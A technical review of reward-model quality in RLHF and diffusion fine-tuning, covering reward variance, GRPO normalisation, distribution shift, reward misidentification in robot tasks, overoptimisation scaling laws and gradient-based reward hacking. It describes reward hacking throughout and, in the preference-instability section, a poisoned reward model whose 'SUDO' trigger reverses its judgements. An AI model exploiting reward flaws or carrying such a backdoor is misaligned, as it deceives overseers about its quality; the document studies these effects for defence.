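The main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward on a prompt to rise by a chosen amount. This minimum is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum tenfold. The result holds for gains in the true reward as well as in the reward model's score, with or without a KL penalty. The proof shows that low variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives small. The higher derivatives matter because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly during training. The constant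 in front is inversely proportional to the square of the maximum output length, so for long outputs the theorem is much more useful for showing how the minimum scales with variance than for estimating actual training times.

Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. The proof constructs such a model by putting all the answers in the correct order but keeping their scores within an interval of width 1/T, which makes the training time grow at least in proportion to T. A second model gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and low scores to all the others, in almost entirely the wrong order. With a thousand possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet training with it reaches the target in a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the policy's initial probability of giving the good answer. The theorem shows that accuracy alone can't predict training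 speed, but it gives no reason to want inaccurate reward models, because the second model is right about the one answer that matters here.

With exact gradients and no KL penalty, multiplying all of the squeezed model's scores by T would speed up training by a factor of T. But real training estimates gradients from samples, and rescaling enlarges the sampling noise too. A reward model can also separate answers that the policy never writes while squeezing together those that it does write, and normalising the scores over a broad collection of answers wouldn't fix that. In the paper's preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends.

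By the same argument, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose A and B are both good answers, and a reward model gives +1 to A and −1 to everything else. A policy that writes A 10% of the time has a reward variance of 0.36. A policy that writes B 10% of the time and A once in a million has a reward variance of 0.000004, so it will hardly learn from this reward model. It would learn quickly from one that gave +1 only to B.

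*MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a score-function update on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The guaranteed improvement is in the reward model's score, which may not match the true reward.

Variance doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. But a reward model that picks answers well may still be bad for training a policy. In an experiment in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at best-of-N, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking when PPO trained a policy on their scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, did not always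 produce a better chat model. It attributes this to most good reward models already scoring above 90, beyond which vulnerability to reward hacking matters more.

### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward model. ArmoRM labelled about 33,000 comparisons for fitting the weaker reward models, which left about 8,000 prompts for policy training. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Five reward models were trained on different mixes of pairs from this policy and pairs from a public dataset, ranging from all policy pairs to none. A sixth used the gold scores but shrank them by a factor of 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. The paper put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy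 with RLOO, using two samples per prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
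| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a fitted reward model raised the gold score more than training on the gold scores directly. With longer training, the gains from fitted models levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could lower the gold score. Accurate models also reached a given gold score while moving the policy less from its starting point.

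After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the gold score. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from six reward models, which by the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. Four further versions of the experiment changed the policy, its earlier training, the gold model or the normalisation. In these, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gold score, and 0.66 to 0.94 with the training score. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold score better than variance alone in all five versions.

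The sixth reward model is also an artificial case. Shrinking the scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts nearly deletes those prompts from training, so slower learning is expected. Because this model combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance, it also lowers the correlation between accuracy and learning speed. The paper acknowledges that this correlation can differ with another set of reward models.

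A second set of experiments paired four public reward models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters, with six policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the gain in the gold score, averaged over three runs. Each reward model's RewardBench score is in the heading.

| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
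| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | **0.176** | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | **0.320** | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | **0.124** |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | **0.167** |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | **0.272** |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | **0.099** |

Each of the three smallest policies learned most from a different reward model, which is consistent with the theory. The larger policies all did best with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score, but the differences in the last row are within the variation between runs. The evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy therefore comes mostly from the 1B models.

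RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training, but it was never the best by the gold score. It ranked 64–68% of the policies' own answers correctly, compared with 70–76% for the other reward models. If r* is the true reward and e is the reward model's error, the variance of the scores is Var(r*) + Var(e) + 2Cov(r*, e), so a reward model can have high variance because its errors are large. Such a model gives the policy a strong gradient, but part of that gradient is the covariance error.

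The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the results that compare one reward model with another also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every output. A real language model shares its parameters between outputs, so training on one changes the probability of others. The experiments made none of these simplifications, and the link between variance and the training score still held.

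### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the scores and so removes the dependence on reward variance. Under GRPO, the policy should therefore learn about as fast from the artificial low-variance reward model as from the gold model.

The drawback is that differences due to error are scaled up too. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the squared advantages in a group of G responses sum to G − 1 whenever the scores differ. If seven of eight responses tie and one is ahead, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the lead is 1 or 0.001. When the differences are as small as the noise in the scores, the advantages still have a typical size of about 1, but chance determines their signs.

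A reward model's errors might have a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts. The true rewards of the sampled answers have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt, but only 0.01 on the second, because its answers are almost equally good. Without normalisation, the second prompt accounts for about 1% of the total squared advantage. Normalisation raises its share to half, although about 99% of the variance in its modelled rewards is error. If part of the error is a slight preference for long answers, normalisation turns it into a strong push towards length on prompts where the answers differ little in true reward.

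Sampling noise grows in the same way. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt, and this bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Drawing more responses reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove the covariance error, because the reward model makes the same mistake every time it sees the same answer.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), however, credits the division with making training more stable, since prompts with widely spread scores no longer dominate the update. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends on how reliable the small differences are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers with a Bradley-Terry style reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.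 *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the step that separates GRPO from Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits it.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, normalisation discards everything except which one scored higher. In larger groups, a single wrong score can distort all the advantages. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which limits the push on the misscored response but not the effect on the others. Take the four responses from the first section, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5. If the reward model mistakenly gives the last one 20, its advantage changes from −1.57 to +1.73. The other three advantages become −0.47, −0.60 and −0.66,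 so the update now pushes the best response down, and the real differences between the three almost disappear.

### Why a good first update doesn't guarantee later ones

Every update changes the policy, and with it the outputs over which the errors matter. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting gap between the average score and the average true reward:

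|E[r_θ] − E[r*]| ≤ C · (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution).

The coverage coefficient C is 1 if the policy matches the distribution that supplied the preference data. More generally, C² is the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the data distribution, averaged over the policy's outputs.

This coefficient can grow very fast. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same width and the policy's mean moves k standard deviations away, C equals exp(k²/2), which is 1.6, 7.4 and 90 for k = 1, 2 and 3. With an error of 0.05 on rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds are 0.08, 0.37 and 4.5, and the last is larger than the whole range of rewards. A similar argument applies to the gradient. If no output is more than M times as likely under the policy as in the data, SD(e) is at most √M times the root-mean-square error on the data.

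A policy can reach these upper limits, so a low error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose that the data distribution and the initial policy both produce a certain flawed answer with a probability of one in a million. The reward model gives this answer 1 when its true reward is 0, and correctly gives every other answer 0.5. The root-mean-square error is only 0.001, and the first update is almost exactly right. But a policy that fully maximises the score ends up producing only the flawed answer, because it scores highest. By then C is 1,000 and the bound is 1, which is exactly how much the reward model overestimates the policy's reward. The true reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.

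*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training with a KL penalty. Its bound on the regret combines the variance of the reward error on the labelled outputs with another coverage factor. This factor is small only if the labelled outputs cover a range of policies between the one that is best for the learned reward and the one that is best for the true reward. It can be arbitrarily large even if the reward errors are bounded.

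In the example, the probability of the flawed answer depends heavily on the strength β of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r_θ(y)/β), so it produces the flawed answer about 2% of the time at β = 0.05, 21% at 0.04 and 95% at 0.03.

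## What happens in practice when preference data is sparse?

The faulty reward models in the last two sections were mostly artificial. Ordinary training produces similar faults, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated robot tasks, for which they could compute the true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

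To get behaviour of varying quality, they replaced between none and all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to compare every pair of the resulting trajectories, so 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a small neural network to each set of comparisons, tested it on 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories, and trained policies for a million steps with its scores as the reward.

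| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy's success rate | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | |
| | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | |
| | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | |

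More data helped a great deal in Feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks. In Reacher, the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 with 780 comparisons to −42.7 with 52,326. Poor policy training can't explain these failures, because the reward models scored the failed policies above policies trained on the true reward. With the largest Reacher dataset, the reward model gave the failed policy 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward 3.4.

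The largest dataset is also less varied than its size suggests. Its 52,326 comparisons involve only 324 trajectories, all made by mixing random actions into one expert's behaviour. The test trajectories were made the same way, so they lack the same kinds of behaviour.

### Which features carried the weight

Tien and colleagues also measured the input gradient by running a trained policy, feeding its trajectory into the reward model, and computing the gradient for every feature at every time step. Plots of these gradients are called gradient saliency maps.

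In Reacher, the reward model had a small positive gradient on the arm's angular velocity, which is not part of the true reward. Fast movement and high reward happened to be slightly correlated in the training data. Because angular velocity can become very large, even a small gradient on it can add a lot of predicted reward, so the policy folded the arm and spun it. The reward model also gave higher scores for increasing the distance to the target along one axis.

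In Feeding, the important input was the signed distance from the spoon to the mouth, which changes sign when the spoon passes the mouth. The gradient on this input should change sign there too, but it stayed almost constant. Most of the training trajectories approached from the front, where moving the spoon toward the back of the head brings it closer to the mouth. The policy learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In Itch Scratching, large gradients on the movements of two arm joints led the robot to turn the end of its arm in circles.

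These maps explain why the trained policies scored well, but they come from states those policies had already reached, so they don't show how wrong the gradient was when training began. Policy training also didn't use the reward model's input gradient directly. The researchers trained Feeding and Itch Scratching with PPO, which uses only the reward model's scores, and Reacher with soft actor-critic, which differentiates a critic instead of the reward model.

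### Missing data, misleading features or distribution shift?

There are several correct explanations for why the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. The dataset had too few trajectories in which the spoon went past the mouth. The reward model relied on a misleading feature, signed distance, when it should have used absolute distance. Policy training then caused distribution shift by moving the robot into states unlike those in the data. In practice, it matters which change would repair the failure: adding comparisons, changing the reward model's inputs, or keeping the policy close to the data.

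Tien and colleagues changed the reward model's inputs. In Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features they removed, so misleading features account for much of that failure. Removing the misleading input didn't help in Feeding, where that input also affects the true reward. When the reward model received no information about the food, the robot spilled the food and then brought the spoon to the mouth, and it succeeded only 4% of the time.

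In the Itch Scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs included all the measurements needed to work this out, but no policy learned to scratch, even with more data, a larger network or perfect labels. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

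Extra data did harm most clearly when the labels were noisy. In one experiment, a simulated judge mislabeled just under 3% of comparisons, and adding more comparisons made the policy worse even though the error rate hardly changed. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

Tien and colleagues examined distribution shift using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. In the Feeding task, a reward model fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one fitted to clean labels (0.165) on the states in the preference data. On the states reached during policy training, the model fitted to clean labels was closer (0.130 against 0.164). Comparing the models only on the preference data would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

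Collecting more comparisons on the trajectories the policy produces is an obvious repair, but it did not fix the policy in a preliminary test. In each round, ten trajectories from the latest policy were added and compared with one another and with the old ones, and both the reward model and the policy were updated. After fifty rounds, the reward model still had very low test error, but the policy still performed poorly.

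A reward model's accuracy can be informative if the test pairs come from outside the training distribution. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on such pairs and policy success on a set of simulated robot tasks. In another simulator, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranked 83% of such pairs correctly for placing an object but only 54% for picking one up, which is barely better than guessing. Measuring this accuracy requires knowing in advance which kinds of unfamiliar behaviour to test.

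### The spread of the comparisons

A policy can do well even when its reward model is poor. In many robot experiments, engineers repeatedly train a policy, compare samples of its latest behaviour and refit the reward model. The policy therefore learns from a series of reward models, each fitted to its behaviour at that stage. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested whether the last reward model was enough on its own in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They froze it and trained new agents on it from random starting parameters.

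Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, for a total of up to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, whereas the clips in one from a 1-million-step run ranged much more evenly from bad to good.

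McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had overfitted to good running, with too few comparisons covering the progression from bad movement to good. A new agent starts out moving at random, so it needs a reward model that ranks bad movements correctly. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers measured only the agents' true reward, so it isn't clear whether the reward model had wrong gradients among bad movements or wrong scores elsewhere. In small environments with finitely many states, they found no significant increase in failures as the original agent trained for longer.

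One of those small environments does isolate the effect of missing data. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one, and the fitted networks gave some places there falsely high rewards. Some new agents optimized for these rewards did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced the false rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues calculated the near-optimal policy for each reward model directly, without following a gradient, so wrong reward values must have caused the failures.

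Tien and colleagues also used HalfCheetah, with data ranging from expert to random behaviour. The reward models trained on their two larger datasets scored good running about as high as the trained policy's behaviour or higher. But the policy trained with the largest dataset succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for the middle-sized dataset. Its reward model gave its behaviour a score of 191 and good running a score of 816. Tien and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy training and think better settings would have fixed it. We would also expect this result if the reward model were right about the best behaviour but had poor gradients on the way there, which they didn't test for.

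Reward models for real robots may have the same gap in their data. *Position* (2026) tested three of them against human rankings, and they ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on simple tasks such as picking up and placing objects. The paper attributes the models' weaknesses to a shortage of explicit failures in the training data and argues that they need examples of bad behaviour, but these accuracy figures alone can't establish the cause.

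*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. Each model was a linear layer on fixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings. It tested all four on answers from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended partly on connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons, and partly on the margin, the gap between the scores the reward model gave the answers. SHP, another of the datasets, had the best connectivity, but UltraFeedback gave higher accuracy because its margins were much larger. The experiment shows only that coverage matters for ranking, since it did not measure gradients or policies.

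### How far does more data go?

The standard experiment on the number of comparisons is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and fitted smaller reward models to the labels. They then optimised against these smaller models with PPO or best-of-n sampling and tracked the gold model's score.

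With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs, and optimising against them gained little. Beyond that point, more data gave higher gold scores and less reward hacking. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, so the small datasets lacked information that longer training could not supply.

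In this experiment, held-out performance was somewhat informative about usefulness. Reward models with the same validation loss tended to reach similar gold scores, whether they achieved that loss with more parameters or more data, although Gao and colleagues describe the evidence as weak. They checked this with best-of-1,000 sampling, which can only choose among answers generated by the initial policy. The behavior of Tien and colleagues' robots could move much further from the data, which may explain why accuracy was so uninformative in their experiments.

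If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score approximately follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gains and β determines how quickly they shrink. Under best-of-n, the highest gold score is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles it. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no equally regular pattern for the amount of data.

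They also used the shape of these curves to separate noise from distribution shift. Suppose that the gold scores follow a normal distribution and the reward model adds independent normal noise. Then each extra point of modelled reward brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

extra points of gold reward. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind can waste effort but can't make the gold score fall. Because the gold score did eventually fall, they attribute the decline mostly to distribution shift. They expect a feature that merely accompanies quality, as length might, to behave much like noise. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot shows that such a feature can do far more damage once the policy pushes it beyond its usual range. Gao and colleagues compared the gold scores with the reward models' own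 scores, but they measured no gradients and didn't test each cause separately, so the division into causes is their interpretation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a clearer rule for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters to label datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. For each fitted model, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

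This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results showed no sign of a threshold near 2,000 comparisons, though these reward models started from much newer language models than the ones Gao and colleagues used.

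Returns diminish rapidly as comparisons are added. On the fitted curve, matching the improvement made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A formula using log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation, and would put the figure at 150 million. The peaks also overstate what is achievable in practice, because the researchers chose N using gold scores, which nobody has outside an experiment.

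Aouad and colleagues explain the curve with a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. The best choice is therefore the top response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows no faster than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. The model accounts for a shortage of data but not for misleading features. In the experiment, all the test prompts were new, so every gain depended on the reward model generalising from one response to another, which the explanation leaves out. The good fit therefore doesn't confirm it. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy and measured no gradient, but they got similar results when they reweighted sampled answers to imitate the outcome of training with a KL penalty.

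### Rewordings that reverse a preference

Final scores can't show how a reward model responds to small changes in an answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this with finite differences, by editing two answers and checking whether their order changes. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair if

R(A) > R(B) but R(A′) < R(B′),

where A′ and B′ are edited versions with the same substance, and people prefer A to B and A′ to B′. For this to happen, the edits must change the difference between the scores by more than the original gap.

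To search for such edits, the study computed the input gradient at each token's embedding, found the five tokens in each answer with the largest gradients, and asked GPT-4o to reword the text there without changing its meaning. It repeated this until the preference reversed, up to fifteen times. A separate test added an endorsement to the worse answer and a warning to the better one, such as a note that it might be harmful. The table shows reversals on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons as a share of the pairs that the model had ranked correctly.

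| Reward model | Correct before editing | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

These rates come from a targeted search, and ordinary paraphrases would presumably reverse far fewer preferences. The rewording results are stronger evidence than the results for added notes, since a warning that an answer is dangerous might reasonably change a person's mind. Still, policy training is a search for wording that scores higher, so weaknesses that random edits seldom reveal could matter there, though the study didn't train any policies to test this.

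The last model in the table shows how little ordinary accuracy can reveal. Its makers deliberately corrupted 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its judgements. It was the most accurate of the four models on unedited pairs and the least susceptible to rewording, yet adding "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences.

The paper attributes the reversals to features that help predict preferences but change easily with the wording. It used a sparse autoencoder to look for them. This is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Rewording shifted a small group of these features strongly and left most almost unchanged. On the harmlessness data, a classifier distinguished reworded pairs that had reversed from the originals with 92–95% accuracy when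 given the sparse features, but only 51–56% when given the raw activations.

Part of that success may come from recognising GPT-4o's style. When Claude did the rewording instead, accuracy for Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. The evidence that the identified features cause the reversals is mixed. In the poisoned model, suppressing 200 of them restored 95.1% of the preferences that "SUDO" had reversed, compared with 14.1% for 200 features chosen at random. For rewording, the figures were 35.4% and 34.8%, so suppressing the identified features worked barely better than suppressing random ones.

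## What goes wrong when an image generator is trained by differentiating through the reward model?

Score-function training can exploit a weak spot in the reward model only after sampling an output that hits it. Several popular methods for training image generators instead follow the reward model's input gradient, which can lead towards a weak spot that no sample has reached.

### From the reward back to the generator

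A diffusion model starts with pure noise, z₀, and removes it over T steps, often 20 to 50. In a common version called flow matching, a network v_φ takes the current noisy image and predicts a direction, and each step moves a short way along it:

z_(k+1) = z_k + h_k v_φ(z_k).

The last z is the finished image y, which the reward model scores against the prompt. By the chain rule, the gradient of that score with respect to the generator's parameters is

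∇_φ r = Σ_k h_k (∂v_φ(z_k)/∂φ)ᵀ J_kᵀ ∇_y r(y).

∇_y r(y) is the input gradient. The matrix of derivatives J_k describes how a small change just after step k would alter the finished image. For the last step, J_k is the identity, so the input gradient reaches the parameters unaltered. For an early step, J_k is the product of the derivatives of all the later steps. If each of 40 steps amplified a change by a factor of 1.2, all 40 together would amplify it by a factor of about 1,500.

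Three methods from 2023 avoid backpropagating through much of this chain. ReFL, introduced in *ImageReward* (2023) along with a reward model of that name, runs most of the steps without tracking gradients. It then estimates the finished image directly from a slightly noisy one and backpropagates through that estimate. DRaFT backpropagates through the last few steps, or only the last one in a variant called DRaFT-LV. AlignProp randomly chooses how many steps to backpropagate through for each update.

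Early steps settle an image's layout and late steps fill in texture and colour, so training only the late steps mostly changes texture and colour. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one generator on the earliest, noisiest quarter of the process, one on the latest, cleanest quarter and one on all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked which of the three results had the worst oversaturation, smoothness or missing detail. They marked the generator trained on the cleanest quarter significantly more often. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, similarly argue that in score-function training, once the structure is fixed, further optimisation can only exaggerate local details.

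### The comparison with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Small changes can add up in a reward model's score too. A 512 × 512 image has 786,432 colour values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and the score has a slope of 0.0001, positive or negative, with respect to each. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, raises the score by 0.31 if every change goes in the favourable direction. If the directions are random, the score typically changes by 0.00035, about 900 times less. People comparing images would notice neither change, and two images chosen for comparison would hardly ever differ in exactly the favourable way.

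The preference data are few compared with the number of directions in which an image can change. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) describes the data behind HPSv2, a widely used reward model, as 798,000 human choices on 433,760 pairs of images, which is fewer pairs than one image has colour values. The labels are also noisy. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 59.7% between the people who made them. Such data can leave many of the reward model's slopes undetermined, as explained in the earlier discussion of off-manifold gradients.

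The comparison has limits. An attacker can design a separate change for each image, whereas training has to find one set of parameters that raises scores across thousands of prompts. Most current generators also produce a compressed image that a decoder expands, so they can't create every pattern of pixels. Training also doesn't require the changes to be invisible. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 is biased towards reddish images, PickScore (another reward model) towards purple ones and ImageReward towards overexposed ones. These biases lead to broad changes that anyone can see in the results, rather than hidden patterns in the pixels.

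### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, take the comparison seriously and borrow their remedy from research on adversarial examples. They propose that a reward model is least trustworthy where small changes to an image can greatly reduce its score. Their measure of sharpness is

S = E[r(y) − min r(y + ε)],

where the minimum is over all changes ε of length at most ρ. Finding the exact minimum would require a search, so they take one step of length ρ straight down the slope:

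S ≈ E[r(y) − r(y − ρ g/‖g‖)], with g = ∇_y r(y).

For small ρ, sharpness is approximately ρ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the input gradient. Doubling every score therefore doubles the sharpness.

Their training method, RSA-FT, raises the lowest score near each image instead of the score of the image itself. Each update goes as follows:

1. Generate an image and compute its score.
2. Find the image change of length ρ that lowers the score fastest, δ = −ρ g/‖g‖.
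3. Find the corresponding change to the generator's parameters, ε_φ = −ρ_w ∇_φ r/‖∇_φ r‖.
4. Generate the image again with parameters φ + ε_φ, add δ to it and compute the gradient of the new score, treating both changes as constants.
5. Apply that gradient to the original parameters φ.

The image change comes from adversarial training, which trains a classifier on deliberately perturbed inputs. The parameter change comes from Sharpness-Aware Minimization, which looks for parameters where nearby parameters also give a low loss. The two changes cover different directions, because changing the parameters changes the image only in ways the generator can produce.

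To first order, the flattened reward is r(y) − ρ‖g‖, so the generator gives up some score to reach places where the slope is gentler. How much this helps depends on the type of error. For the rippled reward x + 0.02 sin(100x), let ρ be half the ripple's wavelength. The exact minimum over the neighbourhood then never slopes the wrong way, because every value that enters the window as it slides right is higher than the one a wavelength behind it. The one-step version reads the slope at a single point half a wavelength away. That slope is 1 − 2 cos(100x), which is negative at a third of all points, just as the original slope was. (In practice, Kim and Sim found that one step predicted generalisation better than several.)

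For the reward y₁ − 50y₂, the lowest nearby score is always about 50ρ below the score at the centre, so flattening subtracts a constant and leaves the false slope unchanged. A steady preference for redder images is an error of this type, so we wouldn't expect RSA-FT to remove it.

Kim and Sim applied RSA-FT to four methods that differentiate through HPSv2: the three from 2023 and DRTune, which tracks gradients at a tenth of the steps. The table shows ImageReward scores for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward was not used in the training. The generator scored −0.069 before this training.

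| Method | Original | Image change only | Parameter change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

The main table gives 1.452 for the last figure, but the text and ablation both give 0.903. With both changes, PickScore also rose in every case, though only from 21.91 to 21.92 for DRTune. The method raised all three scores on larger generators too, usually by less. On FLUX, for instance, ReFL's ImageReward score rose from 0.913 to 0.932.

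RSA-FT also raised HPSv2, the score used for training. AlignProp raised the score only from 23.57 to 24.93 without RSA-FT, but to 32.02 with it. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from more effective training rather than from less exploitation of the reward model.

The size of the image change is also puzzling. The best ρ was 0.01. If that is the length of the change across a whole 512 × 512 image, as the formula implies, each colour value changes by about 0.00001, which is some 350 times less than the smallest step in an image file. Either the reward model's slope varies at an extremely fine scale, or the code measures length differently.

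RSA-FT needs no new labels and no retraining of the reward model, but the second pass roughly doubles the computation for each update. On a standard measure of the distance between the trained generator's images and the original's, RSA-FT reduced drift from 76 to 49 for ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

### Does sharpness explain the hacking?

The main evidence for the explanation is that sharpness correlated negatively with scores from PickScore (−0.802) and ImageReward (−0.669) while Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT and HPSv2.

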